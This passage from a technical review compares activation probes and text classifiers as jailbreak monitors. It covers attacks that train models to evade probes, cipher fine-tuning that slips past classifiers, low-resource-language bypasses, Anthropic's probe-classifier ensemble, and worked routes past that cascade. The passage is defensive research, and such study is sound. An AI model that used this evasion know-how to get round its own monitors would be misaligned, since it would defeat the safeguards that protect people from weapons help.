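As in the circuit breaker studies, a jailbreak counted as a success only if a judge that reads text, here StrongREJECT, scored the reply as harmful. The requests were also openly harmful, because the attacks added suffixes to the original question without disguising it. Input and output classifiers would both have had harmful text to detect.

The experiments therefore show that internal monitors can fail, but not that a probe and a text classifier would fail together. The researchers did not test a text classifier as a defence. They used a text-based judge to select the successful attacks, so those attacks can't be used to measure the judge's recall. Some of the successes may also have been false alarms, since StrongREJECT flagged many harmless replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

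An attacker might not leave the text so plainly harmful if a classifier were present. The searches in this study had two aims, and a text classifier would add a third, because the request or the answer would also have to look harmless. An attack that can fool a probe may not be able to achieve all three.

As with the strongest attacks on circuit breakers, an attacker who can insert arbitrary numbers could leave out the text classifier. The text attacks are more relevant to a company that serves its model over the internet. In the text-attack experiments, the probes that read the reply still had some effect, and a classifier could have read both the request and the reply.

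### Later tests of the monitors

The 2026 conference version of the paper is more cautious than the original. In its abstract, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) describe their results as "nuanced" and add that some probe designs are more robust than others. They still report recall falling from 100% to 0% with a 90% jailbreak rate, and they now call the loss of correctness on SQL an "obfuscation tax". They say their suggestions for better monitors reduce the weakness but don't fully fix it.

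Gupta and Jenner also found large differences between designs. They removed three models' safety training, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for giving harmful answers that a probe missed. The models received only the probe's verdict, not the detailed information about its weights that a white-box attacker has. The table gives the share of harmful prompts for which the probe missed the reply at a 1% false positive rate. The numbers in brackets are StrongREJECT scores from 1 to 5, and Gupta and Jenner suggest not counting results with scores below 2.5 as successes.

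| Model | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest token score | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% (2.8) | 6% (4.8) | 1% (1.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 82% (3.1) | 4% (5.0) | 2% (4.5) |
| Llama-2-7B | 59% (3.9) | 100% (1.0) | 2% (4.5) |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. It remained effective in all three models, and the highest-score probe did in two. In Llama-2, the highest-score probe missed everything, but the replies were no longer harmful. Llama-3 also stopped giving harmful replies when trained against the attention probe, so its 1% result is weak evidence of how hard that probe is to fool.

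Many of Bailey and colleagues' monitors averaged scores over tokens, which may explain some of their weakness. Averaging can't explain all of it, since the SQL monitors used the highest token score and still failed against a white-box attacker. Gupta and Jenner warn that a failed attack may only mean that the training didn't find a way to evade the monitor.

The researchers then tested how much of the evasion came from the text itself by giving the trained model's replies to the original model and running the probe on the original's activations. About 70% of the drop in recall remained, so most of the evasion came from what the trained model wrote rather than changes in how it represented the same words. It had learned to include more tokens that scored as harmless, which lowered the probe's average score. A text classifier would have received the altered replies too, and in the runs against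 averaging probes, StrongREJECT still gave them harm scores of 2.8 to 3.9.

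## Ciphers, encodings and other languages

The attacks on Llama-3 hid harmful answers from the probes but left text that a classifier could have flagged. An attacker who exchanges coded messages with a model instead hides their meaning from any text classifier that can't decode them. The protected model has to decode the messages to answer them, so a probe may still have something to detect.

An attacker can use an encoding or language that the model already knows, or teach it a private code. Teaching it a code requires fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service, but they still run the fine-tuned models on their own computers, so they can monitor them with both text classifiers and probes.

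### Probes on models that had learned a code

In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and four sizes of Qwen3 to converse in encoded text, and the encoded answers got past three text classifiers 99.2% to 100% of the time. The classifiers were Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and one that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons.

The researchers then tested whether probes could detect harmful questions written in the code. They trained the probes only on clear text, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology as harmful examples and 1,140 questions from MMLU, 20 from each of its 57 subjects, as harmless ones. The probes read activations from every layer and combined the scores of several tokens.

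Sel and colleagues ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless encoded questions through the fine-tuned models and through the original models, which could not read the code. On the original models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.27 to 0.46. On the fine-tuned models, it was 0.97 to 0.99 for every model size and both probe designs.

The likely explanation is that a model has to work out what an encoded message means before it can answer. A model that has learned the code seems to represent the meaning much as it would for plain text, so a probe trained on plain text can recognise it. If the model can't read the code, it processes only odd characters, and its activations contain little about the subject.

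Comparing the two versions of each model provides good evidence for this explanation because both received the same text, so a text classifier would have scored each message the same for both. A probe can flag a message only when the receiving model understands it, which is also when the message is dangerous.

The AUROC of 0.27 is well below chance, although Sel and colleagues describe the results on the original models as chance. With 100 questions of each kind, luck alone would rarely give an AUROC below about 0.42. The probe may have scored the harmless questions higher because of a surface feature such as length. It still separated the two kinds of question once the model could read the code.

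### How far the result can be trusted

An AUROC of 0.97 doesn't determine how many attacks a probe would catch at a usable threshold. Suppose three of the 100 harmless questions score higher than every harmful one, and the other 97 score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.97, but at a false positive rate of 1% the probe catches nothing. If instead 97 of the harmful questions score above all the harmless ones and the other three score below them all, the AUROC is still 0.97, but the probe catches 97% of the harmful questions with no false positives.

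Both cases are extreme, but the gap can be large in practice. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, cite a test in which the text classifier ShieldGemma-9B had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. Sel and colleagues' test was also too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, which Anthropic has used to compare classifiers. Measuring a rate that low would require thousands of harmless messages.

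The probe may also have detected biology instead of harm. Most of the harmless training questions came from subjects such as law and history, so a probe could have separated the two groups fairly well by topic. To check for this, the researchers also tested harmful biology questions against harmless biology questions. Their reported range appears to include this comparison, so it is unlikely that the probe was responding to biology alone. But the harmful questions could still have differed in other ways, such as how specialised they were. They were also exam questions about dangerous knowledge rather than requests for help with a weapon.

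Probes can do much worse when harmful and harmless prompts share a topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. Balani and Panda report that one probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 on unrelated prompts to between 0.59 and 0.69 on the matched pairs. That probe was trained on general requests and used only the difference between two averages, so the result may not carry over to Sel and colleagues' probes.

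Sel and colleagues made only limited attempts to defeat the probes. They tried three ways of changing the fine-tuning data to make harmful questions look harmless to the probe, but the AUROC stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. An attempt to dilute the signal within a message also failed. They conclude that evading the probes does not appear straightforward.

However, they do not report training a model directly against the probe's output, which is how Gupta and Jenner taught models to evade some probes. A customer of a fine-tuning service would not normally see that output, but might learn something from which messages the company blocked. Bailey and colleagues' backdoor experiments show that an attacker with full control of training can hide harmful activations even from monitors that the defender trains afterwards. A customer who can only supply data and rewards has less control, but it is unclear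 how much protection that gives.

The experiment also doesn't give a joint bypass rate, because the text classifiers scored 1,280 encoded answers while the probes scored encoded multiple-choice questions. The classifiers missed almost all of the answers, so the joint bypass rate would be close to the probe's miss rate on those same answers, which the researchers did not measure.

If the probe only chose which messages a text classifier examines, the classifier would let nearly all of the encoded answers through.

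### The CIFR benchmark

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared probes and text monitors on the same encoded messages in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B on seven ciphers and on several harmless tasks, such as answering questions about proteins. They called the resulting benchmark CIFR, for Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness.

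They tested four monitors. The first was a linear probe that read a single layer at the last token. The second was a Claude Sonnet model that read the messages as text and was instructed to reject anything that seemed encrypted. The third was the fine-tuned model itself, which judged its own input, and the fourth was OpenAI's moderation classifier, a conventional text filter.

The table gives each monitor's recall on harmful encoded prompts. Some ciphers produce text that looks scrambled, while others hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences. The last column gives the possible range for the share of these prompts that both the probe and Claude miss, based on their separate recall figures.

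| Cipher | Probe | Claude | Fine-tuned model | OpenAI moderation | Missed by both probe and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three scrambled ciphers from the probe's training data | 100% | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden cipher from the probe's training data | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 0% | 0% |
| New hidden cipher, related family | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 0–0.7% |
| New scrambled cipher, known family | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
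| New scrambled cipher, new family | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

The probe and Claude together would have missed at most 0.7% of the prompts in any cipher. Claude caught every scrambled message, probably because it could reject them without reading them, but it missed many of the hidden ones. The probe caught nearly all the hidden messages and did worst on one of the scrambled ciphers.

These results favour pairing, but CIFR's lack of harmless messages in cipher is a serious weakness. Youstra and colleagues left them out because they chose not to define harmless use of a model fine-tuned for harm. A monitor that flagged every encoded message would therefore have perfect recall and no false positives on encoded text. The probe's encoded training examples were all harmful too, so the probe may have learned to recognise codes, or models trained on codes, instead of harm. Sel and colleagues'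 test avoids this problem because its harmless questions were also in code.

Flagging every encoded message might be acceptable for a company whose customers have no good reason to send one. But many customers send data that looks encrypted, such as transaction identifiers, and a monitor that can't distinguish it from a secret message would block legitimate work.

CIFR's probes reached 99.5% recall on a new family of ciphers, although Sel and colleagues imply that they work only on families known in advance. However, Youstra and colleagues describe the new family as the same general type of cipher as several in the training data, so the result provides little evidence about how the probes would handle a very different code. Their paper also reports no adaptive attacks.

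The two studies disagree about whether a probe needs encoded training examples. Sel and colleagues' probes worked after training on clear text alone. Youstra and colleagues found that clear text was not enough, and that adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved detection of other families.

One possible reason is that the studies used different measures. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks messages, while CIFR's accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. If encoding lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but many harmful messages fall below a threshold that a company set on plain text. Sel and colleagues' probes could have had the same problem without it affecting their results.

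The probes also differed. CIFR's probes read one layer at the last token, where Doda found that a signal present earlier in the prompt can fade. Sel and colleagues' models may also have understood the code in that study better, which could have made their activations more like those for plain text. Neither study tests these explanations separately.

Youstra and colleagues looked for other directions that could identify harm. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process 500 times. The first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless messages almost perfectly, and some signal remained until about the 300th. This fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that harm has many internal representations. But if part of the signal came from the presence of a cipher, some of these directions would also partly reflect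 the cipher.

The fine-tuned model can read the cipher, so it can check its own input without a probe. When asked to do so, it caught at least 87% of the messages in every cipher. Youstra and colleagues still classify it as an untrusted monitor, because an attacker who trains the model can also train it to label harmful messages as safe.

### What encoding costs the attacker

Encoding can make a model much less capable, which limits how useful its harmful answers are. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

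Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and 49% under the second. An attacker using the first method would get scientific advice from a model that was barely better than guessing. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces the model's performance less.

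In Sel and colleagues' results, fine-tuning appears to remove most of the performance loss for larger models. The table also shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained, as a share.

| Model | Accuracy in plain text | Accuracy under attack | Advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, first attack, no fine-tuning | 74.2% | 32.3% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4, second attack, no fine-tuning | 74.2% | 49% | 49% |
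| Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned | 65.7% | 62.6% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 53.3% | 48.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 46.8% | 41.2% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 44.8% | 23.7% | None |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 39.8% | 21.6% | None |

Qwen3-14B lost 12% of its original score on GPQA Diamond, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that models with at least 14 billion parameters lose less than 5%. The claim roughly holds for Haiku, which lost about 3% to 5% on three reasoning tests.

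Another encoding got past Anthropic's classifiers 96.8% of the time, but Haiku's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell to 35.7%. Haiku scored 29.1% when Sel and colleagues fine-tuned it with the method behind CIFR's attacks. CIFR's encoded models may therefore have been much less useful to an attacker than those in the newer study.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.97 even on Qwen3-4B, which did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond in code. A model seems to need less understanding for a probe to detect what a message is about than to answer a hard question about it. If probes worked only on models that could reason well in code, attackers could avoid them by using weaker models and accepting worse answers.

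Exchange classifiers, Anthropic's defense against disguised replies, help much less when the model learned the code during fine-tuning, because neither the prompt nor the reply has to include an explanation of it.

### OmniGuard and text classifiers

Human languages are a different problem, because a developer can train a text classifier on them in advance. However, models get most of their safety training in English, and low-resource languages such as Amharic or Khmer have much less text to learn from. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

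Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, compared a probe with text classifiers on the same prompts in 73 languages, counting 20 ciphers as languages. Their probe, OmniGuard, is a small neural network that reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. To choose the layer, they measured how similarly the model represents a sentence and its translation:

U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j

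Here eᵢ is the activation for an English sentence, lᵢ for its translation, and lⱼ for the translation of a different sentence. If English sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.8 with their own translations and 0.3 with translations of other sentences, U is 0.5. A high U means the layer represents meaning similarly across languages, so a probe trained on some languages should work on others.

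For natural languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. A probe on that layer averaged 73.4% accuracy on four collections of toxic text, compared with 59% to 68% for the three other layers tested. The score was much lower for ciphers, which this model had not learned through fine-tuning.

Verma and colleagues trained OmniGuard on about half of the languages, including eight ciphers. The table compares its average accuracy with that of three text classifiers.

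| Monitor | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard, a probe | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, defensive version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

OmniGuard, a probe, was the most accurate in low-resource languages, but PolyGuard, a text classifier, beat it by about six points in high-resource ones. PolyGuard's training set had 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, while OmniGuard's had about 103,000 examples. A text classifier with enough training data can therefore be more accurate than a probe in high-resource languages.

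AegisGuard beat the probe on ciphers by about ten points, but this may not mean it could decipher them. The HarmBench classifier scored almost zero on five of the seven collections that Verma and colleagues translated into ciphers and other languages, and about 50% on the other two. A monitor that flagged nothing would get these results if the five contained only harmful prompts and the other two were about half harmless. If so, a monitor could score 100% on those five by flagging everything it couldn't decipher.

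The same problem may exaggerate OmniGuard's advantage over PolyGuard. On the five harmful collections, OmniGuard scored 87% to 90% and PolyGuard scored 55% to 68%. On the two mixed collections, PolyGuard was slightly ahead, scoring 78.3% and 76.5% to OmniGuard's 76.7% and 75.1%. The mixed collections are an imperfect check because they label offensive comments rather than dangerous requests. But without false positive rates, it is unclear how much of OmniGuard's lead comes from recognising harm and how much from flagging more text.

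Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned PolyGuard on the languages they had used for OmniGuard, then tested both on languages that neither had been trained on. OmniGuard averaged 81.9% and PolyGuard 75.1%. Again, all of OmniGuard's lead came from the harmful collections, and PolyGuard was about one point ahead on each mixed collection.

OmniGuard also had the advantage of a larger model, since its activations came from one with 70 billion parameters, while the text classifiers had at most 13 billion. This advantage is fair in practice because the company has to run the protected model anyway, but it would shrink if the protected model were smaller. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OmniGuard may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand the input.

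A separate experiment disguised harmful requests as computer code. OmniGuard, trained only on plain English, was about 50% accurate on these requests, but fewer than five new examples raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The text classifiers in the comparison improved much more slowly. However, the comparison excluded any that already scored 90% or more, so it doesn't show that probes handle these disguises better than text classifiers in general.

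Text classifiers have covered more languages since then. Qwen3Guard's developers say it supports 119, although *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation from English. *CREST* (2025) describes a text classifier trained on 13 high-resource languages and intended to cover 100 by using similarities between languages. OmniGuard's lead in low-resource languages may therefore be smaller against current systems. But Qwen3Guard let through 99.2% of Sel and colleagues' encoded answers, because developers can't prepare a classifier for a code that an attacker has just invented, as they can for a language like Swahili.

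### Low-resource languages and harder harmless prompts

A probe could help with low-resource languages if models recognise harmful requests in them but fail to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this in 23 languages with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

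A harmfulness direction calculated from ten high-resource languages distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the other languages, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the models represented some prompts as harmful but did not refuse them.

However, harmful prompts of the same kind got lower scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A threshold that worked in English could therefore miss many of them. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold. A company could do this for every language it supports, but not for a private code it doesn't know about.

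Balani and Panda argue that Aziz and colleagues' harmless prompts were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. One test used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, while the other took both harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest, where the harmless prompts sound harmful. In one place, the paper mistakenly describes XSTest's harmful prompts as safe, but its analysis treats them as harmful. The table gives the AUROC for some of the languages.

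| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya-Expanse-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

With ordinary harmless prompts, the English-trained probe seemed to work in every language. With XSTest, it still worked well in Spanish, but its AUROC in Amharic was only slightly above chance, which a new threshold would not fix.

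Poor translation may explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely the back-translations matched the originals. Amharic had the worst match. But Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had scores similar to each other, and the probe's AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

This check is useful but can't rule out translation errors, because some XSTest pairs differ by only a word or two, and a translation could lose that difference and still closely resemble the original. People who speak the languages would have to check the prompts to be sure.

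Another possible cause is how the model splits words into tokens. Qwen used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which may spread the meaning across too many tokens for a probe that reads only the last one. Hindi used about as many tokens as Amharic but had a much smaller drop, so token count can't be the whole explanation. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokens from that of having less training data.

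The study does not include a text classifier, so it doesn't show whether a probe or a classifier better distinguishes harmful Amharic prompts from harmless ones that sound similar. OmniGuard's results don't show this either, because most of its test collections contained no harmless prompts. If the protected model and the classifier both learned too little Amharic, the probe and the classifier may fail on the same prompts.

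## Anthropic's probe and classifier ensemble

Few researchers have run a probe and a text classifier on the same attacks, and even fewer have let attackers respond to the pair. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic did both in 2026. They first compared combinations of safeguards on jailbreaks people had already written. Then they built a system that pairs a probe with an exchange classifier and offered up to $35,000 to anyone who could break it. The system is meant to stop Anthropic's model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

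### Why Anthropic replaced its input and output classifiers

The older system, Constitutional Classifiers, is named after a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial conversations, then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. Anthropic reports that the two classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

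Testers later got past this pair of classifiers by breaking requests into fragments and disguising the replies. The conversation contained evidence of harm, but neither classifier received both the requests and the replies.

An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the reply. Cunningham and colleagues expected it to also help with fragmented requests, because the model often has to reassemble the fragments in its reply. They ran the existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on both the prompt and the reply, without training a new one.

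The exchange classifier did better against human attackers, but some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model rather than from including the prompt as context, because the old output classifier was smaller than Haiku. The protected models also differed, although the researchers doubt this mattered much.

To reduce the extra compute needed to run a Haiku-sized model on every reply, the researchers put a text classifier about one third the size in front of a newer exchange classifier and escalated only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this cascade uses 1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The obvious way to save more was to replace the first stage with something that uses almost no compute.

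### How the probe learns from labels for whole exchanges

In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. The newer probe is still linear, but it reads every layer. At token t, it joins the activations from all L layers into one long list and calculates a raw score:

x(t) = [h(t, 1); h(t, 2); … ; h(t, L)]

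z(t) = w·x(t) + b

On Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the collected jailbreaks got past a probe that used all layers. Probes that used every second or every fourth layer did worse. Using more layers may also make deliberate evasion harder, as it did in Bailey and colleagues' SQL experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test this.

The second change is to average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

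z̄(t) = (1/16) × [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)]

Suppose 15 harmless tokens score −3 each and one odd token scores 12. The odd token alone would trigger a flag, but the average score is (12 − 45)/16, or about −2.1, so the exchange continues. Averaging also dilutes a harmful passage of only a few words, though useful instructions for making a weapon are rarely that short. At run time, the system uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

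The labels create a harder problem because each training exchange has one label, y, for the whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might begin with the same question about laboratory equipment, and only one might later turn to nerve agents. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling the opening harmless in one conversation and harmful in the other. The probe would minimise its total penalty by scoring the opening at 50%, although nothing in it is harmful.

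Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each position a weight that grows with its score:

a(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

L = Σₜ a(t) × [−y log p(t) − (1−y) log(1−p(t))], where p(t) = σ(z̄(t))

The sums run over all positions with a full window of 16 tokens. The part in square brackets is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

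In an exchange with four positions that score −4, −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight and the other three get about 0.1% each. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average of the four penalties.

| Label of the exchange | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the plain average loss is high because of the three low scores at the start. The weighted loss is almost zero, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and flag only the end. Scoring the whole exchange as harmless would still produce a high loss, because four scores of −4 would have equal weight and average to 4.02.

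If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalizes it about four times as much as the plain average does. This suits a system that monitors a reply as the model writes it, because a single false alarm anywhere in a long reply cuts off the rest.

The averaging and the weighted loss each reduced the number of attacks that the probes let through, and probes with both let through the fewest. Training on the highest score so far in each exchange did worse. The researchers suspect this is because the probe then learns from only one position in each training step. Using more than a quarter of the training data did not improve the probe.

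### The test on 7,000 collected attacks

The researchers then compared the probe with the cascade's two text classifiers, which they call "small" and "extra-small". The small one is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one is about a third of its size. Both read the whole exchange.

The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information about weapons. None of these people had contributed training examples. Each system's threshold was set so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. An automated grader decided which replies were harmful.

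On its own, the probe let fewer attacks through than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than either classifier. The WildChat threshold would not reveal this if few WildChat users ask about advanced science.

The researchers combined each pair of classifiers by averaging the two raw scores with a weight α chosen for that pair. The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, clearly fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers was only modestly better than using the better one alone, even though this pair took more compute to run.

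The researchers attribute the difference to the rank correlation, which was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. They conclude that a probe and a text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do.

### Problems with the evidence

The researchers tuned α on the same 7,000 exchanges they used to report the results. This guarantees that a combination looks at least as good as its better member, because α = 0 or α = 1 gives one classifier alone. The bias is probably small, because the researchers tuned only one number, both kinds of pair got the same advantage from tuning, and a plain average was close to the best choice for the probe and small classifier.

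A more serious problem is that the probe was a better classifier on its own than the extra-small model. A strong partner usually helps more than a weak one, even if both make the same kinds of mistakes. The comparison therefore doesn't separate two possible reasons for the probe's advantage, its accuracy and its different evidence. The rank correlation has the same problem, since a weak classifier and a strong one can disagree simply because one of them is noisy. But here the probe was more accurate and still agreed less with the classifier it was paired with, which suggests that it adds information that classifier lacks.

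The probe's contribution to the ensemble may come from the size of the model it uses rather than from reading activations. The probe drew on the computation of Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were smaller models. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might have complemented the small classifier just as well, though it would have required much more compute. Anthropic had such a classifier and used it to label the probe's training data, but did not include it in the published comparison.

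The researchers trained the probe to reproduce the probability that the large text classifier gave each exchange, rather than a plain "harmful" or "harmless" label. If that classifier consistently missed some kind of harm, the probe would have learned to miss it as well. The researchers found that the original labels worked about equally well, so the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on training it with the classifier's probabilities. However, the original labels came from the same constitution and the same process for generating conversations, so they may share some of the classifier's gaps.

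The correlation also covers all 7,000 exchanges, but only about 100 of them got past the probe if its miss rate was 1.4%. The researchers had both scores for every exchange and could have counted the attacks that the probe and the classifier both missed, but they reported only the correlation and the success rates.

Finally, nobody had written these attacks to fool the probe. Their writers faced whichever safeguards Anthropic had in place at the time, most likely text classifiers. If so, the set contains many attacks written to look harmless as text but few or none written to look harmless in the activations, which favours the probe. Bailey and colleagues' probes also did well on existing jailbreaks but often failed against attacks designed to fool them.

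Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may understate the rate of successful attacks against every system. They counted an attack as stopped if the system flagged the reply at any point, but they graded the harm in the complete reply. A flag near the last line would count as stopping the attack even though the user had already read most of the instructions.

### The production system

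The system that Anthropic built for real traffic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a fairly low threshold, a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system calculates a final score from both:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the final score is too high, the system refuses. The probe chooses which traffic the classifier examines, and it also has slightly more than half of the weight in the final decision.

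Anthropic tested the ensemble on Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a system runs on live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the ensemble flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which would have been refused outside the shadow deployment. The ensemble therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

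The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The ensemble's main benefit is that it needs only about one eighth of the text cascade's computation. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% for Anthropic's later version of its original classifiers. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises is relative to the 0.38% it published for the first version of those classifiers. The text cascade without a probe had an even lower refusal rate than the ensemble.

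The probe and the classifier also run on the same software. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in this software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are. One bug could therefore disable both safeguards at once, and measuring how they score attacks would not reveal this risk.

### Two ways past the pair

To see what an attacker faces, suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above −1 and refuses when the final score is above 2. These thresholds are illustrative because Anthropic has not published the real ones.

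| Probe's score | Classifier's score | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.25 | Refused |
| 5 | 1 | 3.2 | Refused |
| 5 | −4 | 0.95 | Allowed |
| −2 | Would have been 8 | None | Allowed without running the classifier |

The last row shows that an exchange only has to pass the probe to get through. The classifier would have rated this exchange as almost certainly harmful, and the final score would have been 2.5, but the system never ran the classifier.

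The low threshold makes this difficult. To avoid escalation, an attacker has to score below the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic throughout the reply, whereas a probe deciding alone at a false positive rate of 0.1% would only require scoring below the top 0.1%. Resembling a legitimate scientist may not be enough. A chemist's everyday questions may well fall in the top 5.5%, because most of Claude's traffic probably has nothing to do with chemistry or biology and the probe tends to flag harmless science. The attacker might have to make the model's activations look like those for a cooking question or a cover letter while it explains how to make a weapon.

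The published results for the production system don't include how many attacks manage this. That number is the most important unknown in the design because it sets a minimum for the whole system's miss rate.

The third row shows the other way a harmful message can get through. The probe gives it a high score for harm, but the classifier's score is so far below zero, indicating harmless text, that it outweighs the probe's. Encoded messages like those of Sel and colleagues, which probes detected but text classifiers missed, could have this effect. The production system can still refuse such a message if the probe's score is high and the classifier's score stays near zero.

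An attacker with ordinary access cannot see the probe's score or the classifier's, and cannot tell whether the classifier cleared an exchange or never received it. This makes it hard for the attacker to work out which safeguard to focus on, although they can still learn from refusals by trial and error.

### The red-team results

Anthropic red-teamed each of its four systems, meaning it invited people to try to break them. Participants received eight questions about weapons and looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model gives.

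Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system that included the probe and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. On the older pair of classifiers, testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and four of these got answers to all eight questions.

These counts are small, so chance plays a large part. The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

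P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

After one event, a 95% interval for λ runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Even one event would be surprising if λ were below 0.025, as would one or none if λ were above 5.57. Dividing both limits by the 198,000 attempts gives the interval in the last row of the table, and the other rows use the same method.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
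|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
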